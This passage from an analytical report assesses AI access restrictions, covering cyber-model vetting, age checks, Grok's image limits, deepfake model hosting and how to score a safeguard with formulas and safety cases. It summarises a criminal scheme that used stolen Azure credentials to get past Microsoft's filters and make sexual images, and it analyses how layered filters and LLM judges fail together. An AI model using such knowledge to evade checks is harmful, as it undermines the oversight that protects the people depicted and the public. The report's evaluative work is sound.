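A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the size of the harm. Suppose 10,000 people apply for vetted access and 10 of them are malicious. The vetting stops 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 5% of the others.

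| | Admitted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1 | 9 |
| Legitimate | about 9,490 | about 500 |

Suppose one malicious user gets through vetting, along with nearly 9,500 defenders. If that user commits a fraud costing $20,000, better equipping the defenders is probably worth the loss. But if the user instead has a 1% chance of causing an attack that costs $10 billion, the expected loss is $100 million, or 5,000 times as much.

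To bring that back down to $20,000 through vetting alone, the developer would have to admit no more than one in 50,000 malicious applicants. It could never demonstrate this, because by the rule of three used earlier for age checks, it would have to run 150,000 malicious test applications and reject every one.

A developer can do more by considering fewer applicants. With 100 applicants and the same proportions, the expected number of malicious users admitted falls from 1 to 0.01. This is a good reason to approve customers separately for GPT-6 Cyber. Where misuse could cause a catastrophe, the developer also needs safeguards that apply to approved users, such as refusing the most dangerous requests and stopping suspicious work in progress.

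The 90% figure also probably overstates how well the vetting works in practice. If refused applicants can try again and each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, each applicant has a 27% chance of getting in within three attempts, so between two and three of the ten would get in on average. Stolen accounts could be a bigger problem. If criminals take over 0.1% of the legitimate accounts in a year, they gain nine or ten accounts, compared with the one that got through the vetting. OpenAI's hardware key requirement may therefore prevent more misuse than a stricter application form would.

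Whether vetting reduces misuse depends on the alternative. It cuts the number of malicious users from ten to one compared with giving everyone the capability, but raises it from zero to one compared with giving it to nobody. Developers prefer the first comparison, but if the capability was previously unavailable, the second is the honest one, and the case for access depends on what the 9,490 defenders accomplish.

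### Sexual images of real people

Half of the dual-use argument also applies to sexual images of real people. A nude made from a photograph can look the same whether or not the person in it agreed, so viewers often can't tell from the image alone whether it is abusive.

The other half fails, because the missing fact is about the person depicted, and the user's profession doesn't supply it. A security engineer's employer can confirm that she is allowed to test a server. No employer, licence or professional body can confirm that a photographer's neighbour has agreed to appear in a nude image. Some people do have legitimate uses, such as performers who want explicit pictures of themselves or a film studio whose actor has agreed to a scene. What makes those uses legitimate is the consent of the person shown, and a developer could check that directly for each image. (Authorised testers of safeguards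 are a genuine exception, but they need the output only to prevent it.)

A developer also does much less harm by refusing everybody a tool for undressing people in photographs than by refusing everybody a cyber model. Without the cyber model, hospitals and banks may stay vulnerable to attacks that it could have helped them prevent. Nobody is less safe without the undressing tool, though a few performers and studios have to make their images some other way.

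A feature that makes nudes from uploaded photographs would also attract a much higher share of malicious applicants than the one in a thousand in the cyber example. If 4,000 of 10,000 applicants wanted images of people who hadn't consented, vetting that stopped 90% of those 4,000 would still let in 400, and each could make images of many people.

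## Checking for routes that avoid the restriction

Paywalls, age checks and vetting control who uses one company's product. Someone who can't get past them may be able to download a similar model, use another customer's account, or go to a service with no restriction. If enough people do this, a restriction can work as designed and still leave total misuse almost unchanged.

Sometimes the developer itself leaves a route open, as with Grok's separate app. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) points out that one model can have several interfaces, so limiting one doesn't stop people from using the others. An assessor should list routes through the developer's own interfaces first, because the developer can close them but has much less control over other routes.

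### What a download page can control

Some developers of open-weight models make people accept a licence before downloading the parameters, and some review each request. Both steps are access restrictions, but they apply only to people who use the original download page. Anyone who has the parameters can pass a copy to someone who never saw the licence or the approval form. The developer can close the page, but it can't recall the copies, update their safeguards or see how people use them.

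An approval step is better than a licence click because the developer learns who the first recipients are and can turn some away. But only one of them has to share the file. If each of *n* approved people has an independent probability *p* of passing it on, then:

Chance that a copy escapes = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.5%, the chance is about 10% with 20 approved people and over 99% with 1,000. Approval can therefore protect a small trial among known researchers, but offers almost no lasting protection once a developer approves thousands of people.

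### The Oxford study of deepfake models

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) of the Oxford Internet Institute counted downloadable *model variants* made to reproduce a real person's likeness. A model variant is an existing open-weight image model that someone has trained further. The researchers used the public records of Civitai and Hugging Face, two sites where people share models, up to December 2024. They didn't generate any images.

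They first collected all 34,439 variants on Civitai that creators had tagged "Celebrity". People had downloaded these almost 15 million times since November 2022. The researchers then searched both sites for variants of two popular model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, and left out rarely used ones. They labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand, using names and descriptions. Just over 2,000 were meant to depict identifiable people, and 96% of those people were women.

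Not all of the targets were famous. One person tagged as a celebrity had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Making a variant takes only a small set of photographs and a consumer computer. People without the skill could pay for results through Civitai's system of paid requests, which *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) describes.

The 15 million downloads can't be converted into a number of sexual images, because one download can produce thousands of pictures or none. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" variants had the tag "sexy" and 0.2% had the tag "nude", though creators had a reason to avoid those tags because Civitai banned suggestive depictions of real people. The study also missed any variants that people kept to themselves or exchanged privately, so it can't give a minimum or maximum for the total. It does show that the capability was widely available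 a year before the Grok scandal.

Civitai's ban had a gap typical of rules on download pages. According to Hawkins and colleagues, it covered only the sample images on the site, so a variant could stay up as long as those images complied. They suggested that hosting sites require evidence of the depicted person's consent before accepting a variant, a check that would at least happen before anyone had made a copy.

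### What hosting sites have changed since

In 2025, Civitai stopped paying creators for content depicting real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Is Banning AI-Generated Incest and Diapers*. Then in May it banned models of real people altogether. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* attributes the ban to pressure from payment processors and to new legislation. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that a similar site, Tensor.Art, "temporarily" restricted pornographic models and models of celebrities, also because of payment processors.

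Civitai was removing the variants for everyone, which is a stronger measure than restricting access, but copies survived. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had saved the variants before Civitai deleted them and uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face. University of Zurich researchers found that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000.

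At most about one in ten had therefore reappeared there when 404 Media counted. This doesn't mean the ban removed 90% of the problem, because users presumably saved the most popular variants first and may have kept many others on their own computers. But variants of little-known people probably became harder to find. Comparing monthly downloads of the surviving copies with monthly downloads on Civitai before the ban would give a much better estimate of its effect.

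It isn't clear that Hugging Face forbids these models. Hawkins and colleagues quote a policy against content published without the consent of the people represented, while 404 Media found nothing that explicitly rules out models of real people. Hugging Face didn't answer 404 Media's questions.

### Other people's accounts

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure OpenAI Service, mainly to businesses. In late July 2024 it discovered that someone was using customers' credentials to generate illicit content, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. It sued ten unidentified people that December.

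Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) alleges that a group collected credentials that customers had exposed publicly, used them to get into the service, altered what it would do, and resold access. It says the buyers made sexual images of celebrities, among other things. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It attributed the tools to six people in all and alleged that another ten had used them.

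Identity checks would have given Microsoft information about its customers but not about these users. The customers were real businesses or people who had no part in the abuse, and records of the misuse would have pointed to them first. Restrictions based on identity therefore rely on the account holder being the person at the keyboard, as do all checks made only at registration, including proof of age and professional vetting.

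Counting stolen accounts understates the problem, because one stolen credential can be resold to many people. According to an email sent to Microsoft's lawyers, one service connected with the scheme had over 3,500 users. Nobody has publicly confirmed that figure, and some of the emails the lawyers received came from suspected members trying to blame one another.

The case is weaker evidence against identity checks than it may seem. The group had to find credentials, build tools and get past Microsoft's filters, and Microsoft could investigate because everything ran on its own computers. It seized a website that the group relied on and prepared to refer suspects to the police. A developer could do none of this if the model ran on a stranger's laptop. Microsoft also claims that its lawsuit was a powerful deterrent, but its evidence is that members panicked and turned on each other, and it doesn't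 report how much misuse there was afterwards.

An assessor should ask the developer how quickly it notices that a stranger is using an approved customer's account, and what the stranger could do in the meantime. What the stranger could do depends on which filters still apply to approved customers.

### Nudification services

People don't need a stolen account to make a fake nude, because there is an industry that sells them. *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies online harms, identified 181 websites where users could upload a photograph of a real person and get a sexualised image or video. Together, the sites averaged more than 40 million unique visitors a month from December 2025 to March 2026, though a person who used two sites probably counts twice.

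The sites typically give new users a few free images and then charge for more, sometimes as little as a dollar each, so a person unwilling to pay $8 a month for Grok could find a cheaper substitute. Of the 163 sites that seemed to be accessible from Britain on 1 April 2026, two verified that users were adults, 61 asked them to click a box, and 100 did neither. Even if a mainstream company's age check worked very well, a determined 15-year-old could use one of these sites instead.

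These services are also easy to find. The ten most visited sites received a quarter of their visits from ordinary search results. Their operators advertise on mainstream platforms too, sometimes through networks of fake accounts, as Graphika's *Don't Look at This Photograph* documents.

Other companies can make substitutes harder to reach. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found nudification apps in Apple's and Google's app stores in March 2026, but the same searches did not find them in June. If the apps stay hard to find, a mainstream developer's restriction becomes more valuable even though the developer has done nothing new.

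### Whether Grok's users moved elsewhere

If the January limits on Grok displaced misuse, traffic to nudification sites should have risen afterwards. Traffic figures exist from before and after the limits, and Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* gives the earlier one.

| Source | Sites | Period | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Ten of the leading nudification sites it tracks | October 2025 | Over 10 million visits |
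| Institute for Strategic Dialogue | The ten most visited of its 181 sites | December 2025 to February 2026 | 161 million visits, or about 54 million a month |

The apparent fivefold growth in traffic neither establishes displacement nor rules it out, because the two lists are different. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue included face-swapping tools and general image editors with poor safeguards, some of which may have many harmless users. Its total also begins in December, so it combines visits from before and after the limits.

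Even a consistent list of sites might not reveal a move away from Grok. Suppose 100,000 people left Grok for these ten sites and each made five visits a month. That would add 500,000 visits a month, less than 1% of the sites' traffic. Indicator found that visits to the ten sites it tracked rose by 4% in the six months to October 2025, when there was no such limit, so a 1% increase would be indistinguishable from normal variation. Publicity could also raise traffic. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 5.6 times as much news coverage of synthetic intimate images in January as in December.

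A useful study would follow the same sites week by week, leave out general-purpose editors, and compare countries where X had many users with countries where it had few. It would still miss people who switched to a model running on their own computer.

In an older case, people clearly did move. In February 2018 Reddit banned a forum with over 90,000 subscribers that specialised in face-swapped sexual images of celebrities. According to Ding and colleagues, many members migrated to a dedicated website. It had more than 650,000 users when it shut down in May 2025, after a provider of an essential service cut it off. The ban helped move a community from a general platform to one devoted to the abuse, but it can't be blamed for all of the website's growth, since the technology improved enormously in those seven years.

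### The argument that restrictions fail once capabilities spread

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that, in cybersecurity, restricting any one model does less to prevent misuse overall as more models gain the same capability. Open-weight releases remove every control that a developer applies while running a model. Restricted models can leak, or others can build equivalents. A small amount of further training can undo a model's refusals.

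The argument is stronger because of the attacker they assume, a criminal who wants to make money from many victims and is limited mainly by human labour. This criminal can tolerate an AI system that usually fails, because each attempt costs so little. The criminal therefore doesn't need the best model, and keeping it away from criminals may not protect people from attacks that use the second-best.

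One objection is that criminals may be slow to adopt tools that are unreliable or likely to get them noticed. Zhuo and colleagues reply that criminals adopted phishing kits and other automation while it was still unreliable, because these tools lowered costs.

Zhuo and colleagues still support access restrictions. They want to build AI systems that can attack, use them to find weaknesses before attackers do, and confine them to closely audited test environments. They propose releasing these systems in stages according to capability, with access controls that limit the most dangerous functions to authorised users. Their plan depends on restrictions holding for at least a while. The disagreement is about how long they hold and how much defenders can do in that time, which differs greatly between hacking and sexual images.

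### Casual users, public platforms and delay

Some people will misuse a tool that is readily available but won't go looking for another. There is weak evidence consistent with this for sexual images. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted over 33,000 public requests in February 2026 for Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance, and over 15,000 in March, both well below the January peak. People asked less once Grok appeared to have stopped complying, but the trend was fading anyway, and the count doesn't show whether those who stopped asking went elsewhere. In cybersecurity, this argument is weaker still for the criminals Zhuo and colleagues describe, who attack for profit and will put in the effort if it pays.

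The Microsoft case provides some indirect support. Free open-weight image models were available in 2024, yet people sought stolen access to a commercial service. They must have found it better or easier to use, so the free models weren't perfect substitutes.

A stronger reply for sexual images is that a tool built into a social network does more harm than the same tool elsewhere. Grok produced far more of these images than the other leading sites, by Genevieve Oh's count, and it posted them in replies to the women depicted. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue concluded that many people requesting them wanted the woman to know and others to see. A private nudification site doesn't provide that audience. Its users can post the images on X themselves, but that takes another step, and X can remove the post. So restricting Grok's public replies could reduce harm even if every excluded user made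 the same number of images somewhere else. This reply matters little for cybersecurity, where attackers usually don't want the victim to notice.

Delay is most valuable in cybersecurity, where a head start can let defenders fix flaws before attackers find them. How much this is worth depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the restricted one:

Time protected = open-weight lag − time needed to find, fix and install

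If the lag were six months and defenders needed two months to fix a flaw, the fix would be in place four months before attackers had a tool that could have found it. If the lag were only one month, attackers would have the tool a month before the fix. The lag has to be measured on the task in question rather than on general ability, because an open-weight model could be far behind on the hardest attacks but already good enough for routine ones. Zhuo and colleagues also point to embedded devices and small web services that hardly anyone maintains. If nobody installs a fix, a longer lag only postpones the attack.

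For sexual images, restricting access now causes hardly any delay. The models that Hawkins and colleagues counted were available by the end of 2024, and anyone can buy the same result from a website. A delay also wouldn't give anyone time to repair a flaw, because the abuse starts with an ordinary photograph of someone's face. A developer that restricts a nudifying feature today therefore can't claim to be giving the people in the photographs time to protect themselves.

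## Scoring a restriction: a worked procedure

An assessor who has tested a check and looked for routes around it has several separate findings, such as an error rate, a list of unrestricted products and perhaps some traffic figures. To turn them into a score, the assessor can work through eight steps:

1. Name the harm and the misuser. "Sexual images" is too broad to test, but "adults making nudes of people they know" is specific enough.
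2. State the claim: what the restriction should reduce, by how much, and compared with what.
3. Test the check on people it should stop and on people it should admit.
4. Establish the coverage, the share of the misuse that runs through the restricted products.
5. Estimate displacement.
6. Measure the outcome by counting the harm itself, with a comparison that shows what would have happened anyway.
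7. Count the cost to legitimate users.
8. Set a date for review, and name events that would bring it forward, such as a new model.

The assessor can stop at the second step if the check has no connection to the harm. For example, an age check gets no credit for preventing adults from making nudes of other adults, however accurate it is.

Writing the claim down before testing also stops a company from picking whichever claim its results support. The British AI Security Institute sorts safeguards into those that keep malicious users out of a system, those that stop them once they have access, and those that keep the other safeguards working. The company should state in its claim which of these the restriction is supposed to do.

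The score won't show whether the company should have chosen a stronger measure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranking of safety measures that engineers use in other industries. Engineers should first design the danger out, then add guards, and rely on instructions last, because guards can fail and people may ignore instructions. An access restriction resembles a guard. If a company could have removed a nudifying feature without losing anything useful, it should explain why it restricted the feature instead.

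### A simple estimate

The results of steps three to five fit into one formula:

Reduction = coverage × share of misusers blocked × (1 − displacement)

Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of the misuse happens through the restricted product, the check blocks 90% of misusers, and 30% of the misuse it blocks moves elsewhere. The check then removes only about 38% of the misuse (0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7).

As with Grok's subscriber limit, the second input is the blocked users' share of the misuse, not their share of all users. Someone who pays to continue has passed the check, so they count as not blocked.

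The next table varies one input at a time and holds the other two fixed. The ranges are also invented, but they reflect how well assessors usually know each input.

| Input | Starting value | Reduction if this input were perfect | Plausible range | Reduction across that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 60% | 63% | 40–80% | 25–50% |
| Share blocked | 90% | 42% | 85–95% | 36–40% |
| Displacement | 30% | 54% | 10–70% | 16–49% |

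Coverage offers the most room for improvement. Perfecting the check would gain four percentage points, while extending the existing check to all the company's products and everyone else's would gain 25. In general, the company should work on the smallest of the three multiplied factors.

Displacement causes the most uncertainty because hardly anyone measures it. The assessor's time is therefore better spent finding out where blocked users went than narrowing the range for the check's error rate from ten points to two. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers and outside researchers have begun exploring models of residual risk, which can use this kind of sensitivity analysis to find the factors that matter most.

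Coverage also depends on the claim, and companies can make a narrow claim while letting readers assume a broader one. If a company claims that children can't get adult images from its generator, the relevant total is what children get from that generator, and coverage could be 100%. If it claims to reduce children's exposure to pornography, the total also includes what they see on every other site, and coverage may be tiny.

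For pornography websites, researchers have measured all three inputs. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, an economics paper, studied individuals' browsing after American states passed age verification laws. The laws led prominent sites to restrict access for everyone in those states, including adults. Of every 100 hours people had spent on the top adult sites, about 50 had been on sites that never restricted access. Another 30 hours continued despite the restrictions, 10 moved to unrestricted sites, and 10 stopped.

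In the formula, coverage was 50%. The restrictions blocked 20 of the 50 covered hours, or 40%, and half of those 20 hours moved elsewhere. The reduction was therefore 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%. This shows how three moderate values multiply into a small one, but it doesn't test the formula, because all three inputs come from the same 100 hours.

Weaker data can make displacement look much larger or smaller than it was. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) used Google search trends to study the same laws. An earlier version, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, reports that searches for the main compliant site fell by 51% within three months, while searches for a non-compliant one rose by 48.1%. These figures don't show that nearly everyone moved, because each percentage is relative to that site's own starting level. The gain would have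 been 94% of the loss if the two sites had started with equal numbers of searches, but 19% if the non-compliant site had started with a fifth as many.

The formula treats displaced misuse as just as harmful as the original, which is too pessimistic when abusive images move from public replies to a private site. If displaced images did half as much harm in the first example, the last factor would be 1 − (0.3 × 0.5), or 0.85, and the restriction would reduce harm by 46%.

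### Combining a check with a filter

Companies often use a check and a filter together. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the probability that every layer of protection misses an attack is the product of the layers' individual probabilities of missing it, provided that the layers fail independently.

Suppose people make 1,000 attempts to create an abusive image. The check lets through 10% of attempts, and the filter misses 20% of attempts when tested on the general public. Multiplying gives 2%, or 20 images.

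But the people who get past the check may be the most determined, and determined people are also better at getting past filters. If the filter misses 70 of the 100 attempts that reach it, the result is 70 images. The correct calculation is:

Joint failure rate = check's failure rate × filter's failure rate among people who passed the check

Without that last figure, an assessor knows only that the joint rate is between zero and 10%, the smaller of the two failure rates. Testers should therefore try the filter from accounts that have passed the check. The Frontier Model Forum notes that separate tests are better for locating a weakness, while combined tests show more clearly how the system will behave in use.

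The calculation also shows how much the check adds to the filter. The filter alone would have let through 200 images, and with the check it lets through 70. Although the check stopped 90% of attempts, it removed only 65% of the images that the filter would have missed.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how far real safety layers depart from independence. The layers screened actions that an AI system proposed to take on a computer, including 560 that they should have blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of those 560. If they had failed independently, 1.1% would have got past both, but 5.2% did. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4% on its own, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of the judges, close to the 1.4% expected if the two failed independently.

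An age check and an image filter use very different information, so they may behave more like the rules and the judge. But nobody in Yang's test was adapting to beat both layers, and someone determined to make a nude image of a colleague might. Yang also found that an extra set of rules cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth but caught nothing that groups of three judges had missed. A company could likewise improve its age check without improving the protection users get from the whole system.

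Layers can also fail together from a common cause. *SAGE* (2026) shows mathematically that if an event defeats every layer and has a 1% chance of happening, adding layers can't justify a claim that the joint failure rate is below 1%; the event itself has to become rarer. The theft of a vetted customer's account is such an event if vetted customers are exempt from the filter. The thief passes the check and avoids the filter at once, so there is no separate filter failure rate to multiply by.

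### Safety cases

A restriction that removes 38% of misuse may still leave far too much. Deciding whether the remaining misuse is acceptable requires a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition from a British defence standard and distinguishes two kinds. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't do the dangerous thing. In a control case, the developer accepts that the model can do it but argues that the safeguards are sufficient. Access restrictions belong in control cases because they leave the capability in the model.

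*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a full example of a safety case for an imaginary developer. Its main claim is that an AI assistant doesn't raise the expected harm from one class of risks above a set threshold. The developer uses model tests and expert judgement to argue that the assistant could do so only by helping novices through a specific route to large-scale harm. A novice here has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and a serious attempt takes more than two weeks.

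The developer then measures how much its safeguards slow such a person down. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and a paid red team tries to get the assistant to fulfil them. This gives a curve for each tester, showing how the number of requests fulfilled rises with the time spent evading safeguards.

This step accounts for the access restriction, which is an identity check. The developer bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests, and the identity check makes it hard for a banned user to open a new account. Banning the testers would disrupt the main test, so the developer instead tells them when they would have lost an account and adds time to their score. A separate team tests the identity check to measure how much time to add. Experts then adjust that figure to account for illegal methods that the team can't use.

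Next, an "uplift model" converts the delay into risk:

Risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts, *D* is the expected damage from a successful attempt, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to spend. Uplift is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant. The safeguards reduce risk because people take longer to reach the same chance of success, and some give up first.

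Suppose a novice needs answers to 100 requests and makes five a day, which takes 20 days. Evading the filters takes ten more. The novice also loses eight accounts, and the identity check makes each replacement take five days, which raises the total from 30 days to 70. If half of all novices would persist for 30 days but only a tenth for 70, the identity check cuts the number who get all 100 answers by 80%.

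But the check adds those 40 days only because the filters detected the novice eight times. If they had missed every request, there would have been no bans, and the identity check would have added nothing after registration. Anyone assessing such a check should therefore ask how often the company bans people for the misuse in question.

The imaginary developer also follows three policies. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold, keeps testing after release, and corrects the deployment within a month if a test predicts that the risk will exceed the threshold. As a last resort, it restricts access further. To check that a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold.

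Finally, the developer assembles the safety case, with evidence for each claim. The developer has to show, among other things, that the red team was at least as capable as real novices, that its tests didn't understate the risk, and that the safeguards will stay in place.

This example fits sexual images badly in one respect. Clymer and colleagues say such a case is hard to make where somebody can do significant harm with a few requests. A user can generate a nude with one request and post it within a minute, so a month to respond would be useless. The assessor can keep the structure of the argument but should replace the time spent on evasion with the number of abusive images that get through.

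For instance, a company might claim that its image editor will produce no more than 100 sexual images of non-consenting people a month. Without a subscription requirement, users would make 200,000 attempts a month, and the filter would miss 0.5% of them, leaving 1,000 images. The requirement cuts the attempts to 80,000, which leaves 400 images. If the remaining users are more persistent and the filter misses 1% of their attempts, 800 images remain. The restriction helps either way, but the safety case fails because both totals exceed 100.

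Clymer and colleagues call their own uplift model a toy with highly uncertain inputs. Ziosi and colleagues doubt the safety-case method itself. Engineers developed safety cases for mature technology, and a safety case can't rule out risks that nobody has thought of, so it can create a false sense of safety. An assessor can still use one to find gaps, because the developer has to state every assumption, which others can then challenge.

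### Three restrictions side by side

A score needs a category, a range and a list of missing evidence. The category is "direct" if the check tests something that largely determines whether the use is harmful, and "supporting" if it only deters misuse or helps to trace it. The range comes from the formula.

The table scores the subscriber limit on Grok's public replies, age checks on British pornography services, and vetting for advanced cyber functions such as OpenAI's. All three estimates are illustrative. Most of the inputs for the subscriber limit and the vetting are guesses, and only the estimate for age checks uses much measured data.

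| | Subscriber limit against non-consensual imagery | Age check against minors' exposure to pornography | Vetting for cyber functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer abusive images from Grok as a whole | Fewer children reach pornography | Fewer attacks that need these functions, compared with open release |
| Category | Supporting | Direct | Direct |
| Coverage | 30–80% | 50%, combined with displacement | 50–90% |
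| Share blocked | 30–90% | 40–95% | 70–97% |
| Displacement | 10–60% | Included under coverage | 20–80% |
| Estimated reduction | 4–65% | 20–48% | 7–70% |
| Missing evidence | Subscribers' share of the images; misuse in the app and on the website; where free users went | Exposure before the checks; children over 14; how often the checks let children in | Malicious applicants approved; stolen accounts; how soon open-weight models catch up |
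| Main cost | Free users lose a tool that most used harmlessly | Adults must prove their age or go without | Genuine researchers wait or are refused |
| Review | After weeks, and whenever the filter changes | Yearly | With each new model or open-weight rival |

The lower end of each range combines the worst value of every input, and the upper end combines the best, so the true value is probably somewhere in between. The range for the subscriber limit is so wide that it mainly reflects how little outsiders know. xAI could narrow it considerably by publishing what share of the abusive images came from subscribers.

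The age check's figures come mostly from Ofcom, which tracked visits to pornography services by children aged 8 to 14 from October 2025 to March 2026. According to YouthLink Scotland's *Age Checks Helping Make Online Experiences Safer for UK Children*, a summary of Ofcom's findings, 8% of children tried to reach pornography, and half of those reached only sites with age checks. If every check had held, about half of the children who tried would have been kept out. The low estimate assumes that the checks stop only 40%, as in the American study, though that study also covered adults and measured hours instead of children.

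YouthLink Scotland also reports that 87% of these children's visits lasted under 30 seconds. That fits with children leaving when they reached an age check, but some may have clicked on the site by accident. The study began after the checks were in place, so it can't show how many children got in before. It also leaves out 15- to 17-year-olds, who are more likely to pass a facial age estimate because they look older.

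Coverage would be the easiest input to improve. Britain's ten most popular pornography sites all have age checks, but Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* found that almost half of the pornography services children visited had none. Ofcom estimates that people in the UK visit around 20,000 such services, so putting checks on only the largest leaves many others without them.

Vetting has the highest upper estimate because attackers have few substitutes for functions that only the best models offer. That advantage shrinks as open-weight models improve, so the score needs frequent review. The score would be negative if vetting were compared with keeping the functions locked, since vetting would then only add users. Because a single attack can be catastrophic, even a 70% reduction may not support a safety case.

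Until the company supplies the missing evidence, the assessor should credit the restriction with only the low end of the range. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the EU Code of Practice requires a safety margin for uncertainty about how well mitigations work, and that developers often leave it out. Using the low end is a simple way to include one. It also rewards a company for publishing data, because narrowing the range will usually raise the low end. The assessor should publish the inputs as well, since Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single risk score can hide uncertainty and suggest false precision.

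The formula excludes the burden on legitimate users because people disagree about how many adults it is acceptable to inconvenience to protect one child. That burden should appear beside the estimate, in comparable units. In the earlier example of a service with a million users, the age check blocked 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, or one adult for every two minors. If 30% of those minors found the same material elsewhere, the check protected only 63,000, or 1.4 minors for every adult blocked.

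A restriction can harm people who never use the service. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) warns that governments trying to make age checks effective may be tempted to restrict privacy tools and open-source operating systems.

### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to count the users a restriction excludes instead of the harm it prevents. The Independent's *UK porn site traffic plunges since age checks* reports a sharp fall in visits to popular pornography sites after checks became mandatory in July 2025. Some of the lost visitors were adults who didn't want to prove their age, so the fall doesn't show how many children the checks protected. Likewise, excluding 99% of X's users from an image tool doesn't show how much harm was prevented.

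Counting checks is no better. Among British children asked to prove their age online, the share who faced a highly effective check rose from 25% to 43% between July 2025 and January 2026, according to YouthLink Scotland. Yet *Online Safety*, the law firm RPC's summary of Ofcom's findings, says the regulator had seen no material reduction in the amount of harmful content services showed to children.

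Assessors also give credit for announcements. A company may announce a restriction before it works, apply it to only some users, or quietly drop it a month later. The score should therefore count a restriction only from the day testers first confirm that it works. X's January 2026 promise that Grok would stop putting real people in revealing clothing would have earned no credit under this rule, because reporters were still getting such images two weeks later.

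Testing only one product can make a restriction look far better than it is. Suppose a company's app accounts for 70% of the misuse and its website for 30%. A check that blocks 95% of misuse in the app but doesn't exist on the website would score 95% if tested only in the app. Overall, it blocks 66.5%, and less if some of the blocked users move to the website.

Companies and assessors can also count the same prevented image twice. In the earlier example of 1,000 attempts, the check alone stops 900 and the filter alone would stop 800. A company that credits both safeguards in full is claiming to have prevented 1,700 images from 1,000 attempts.
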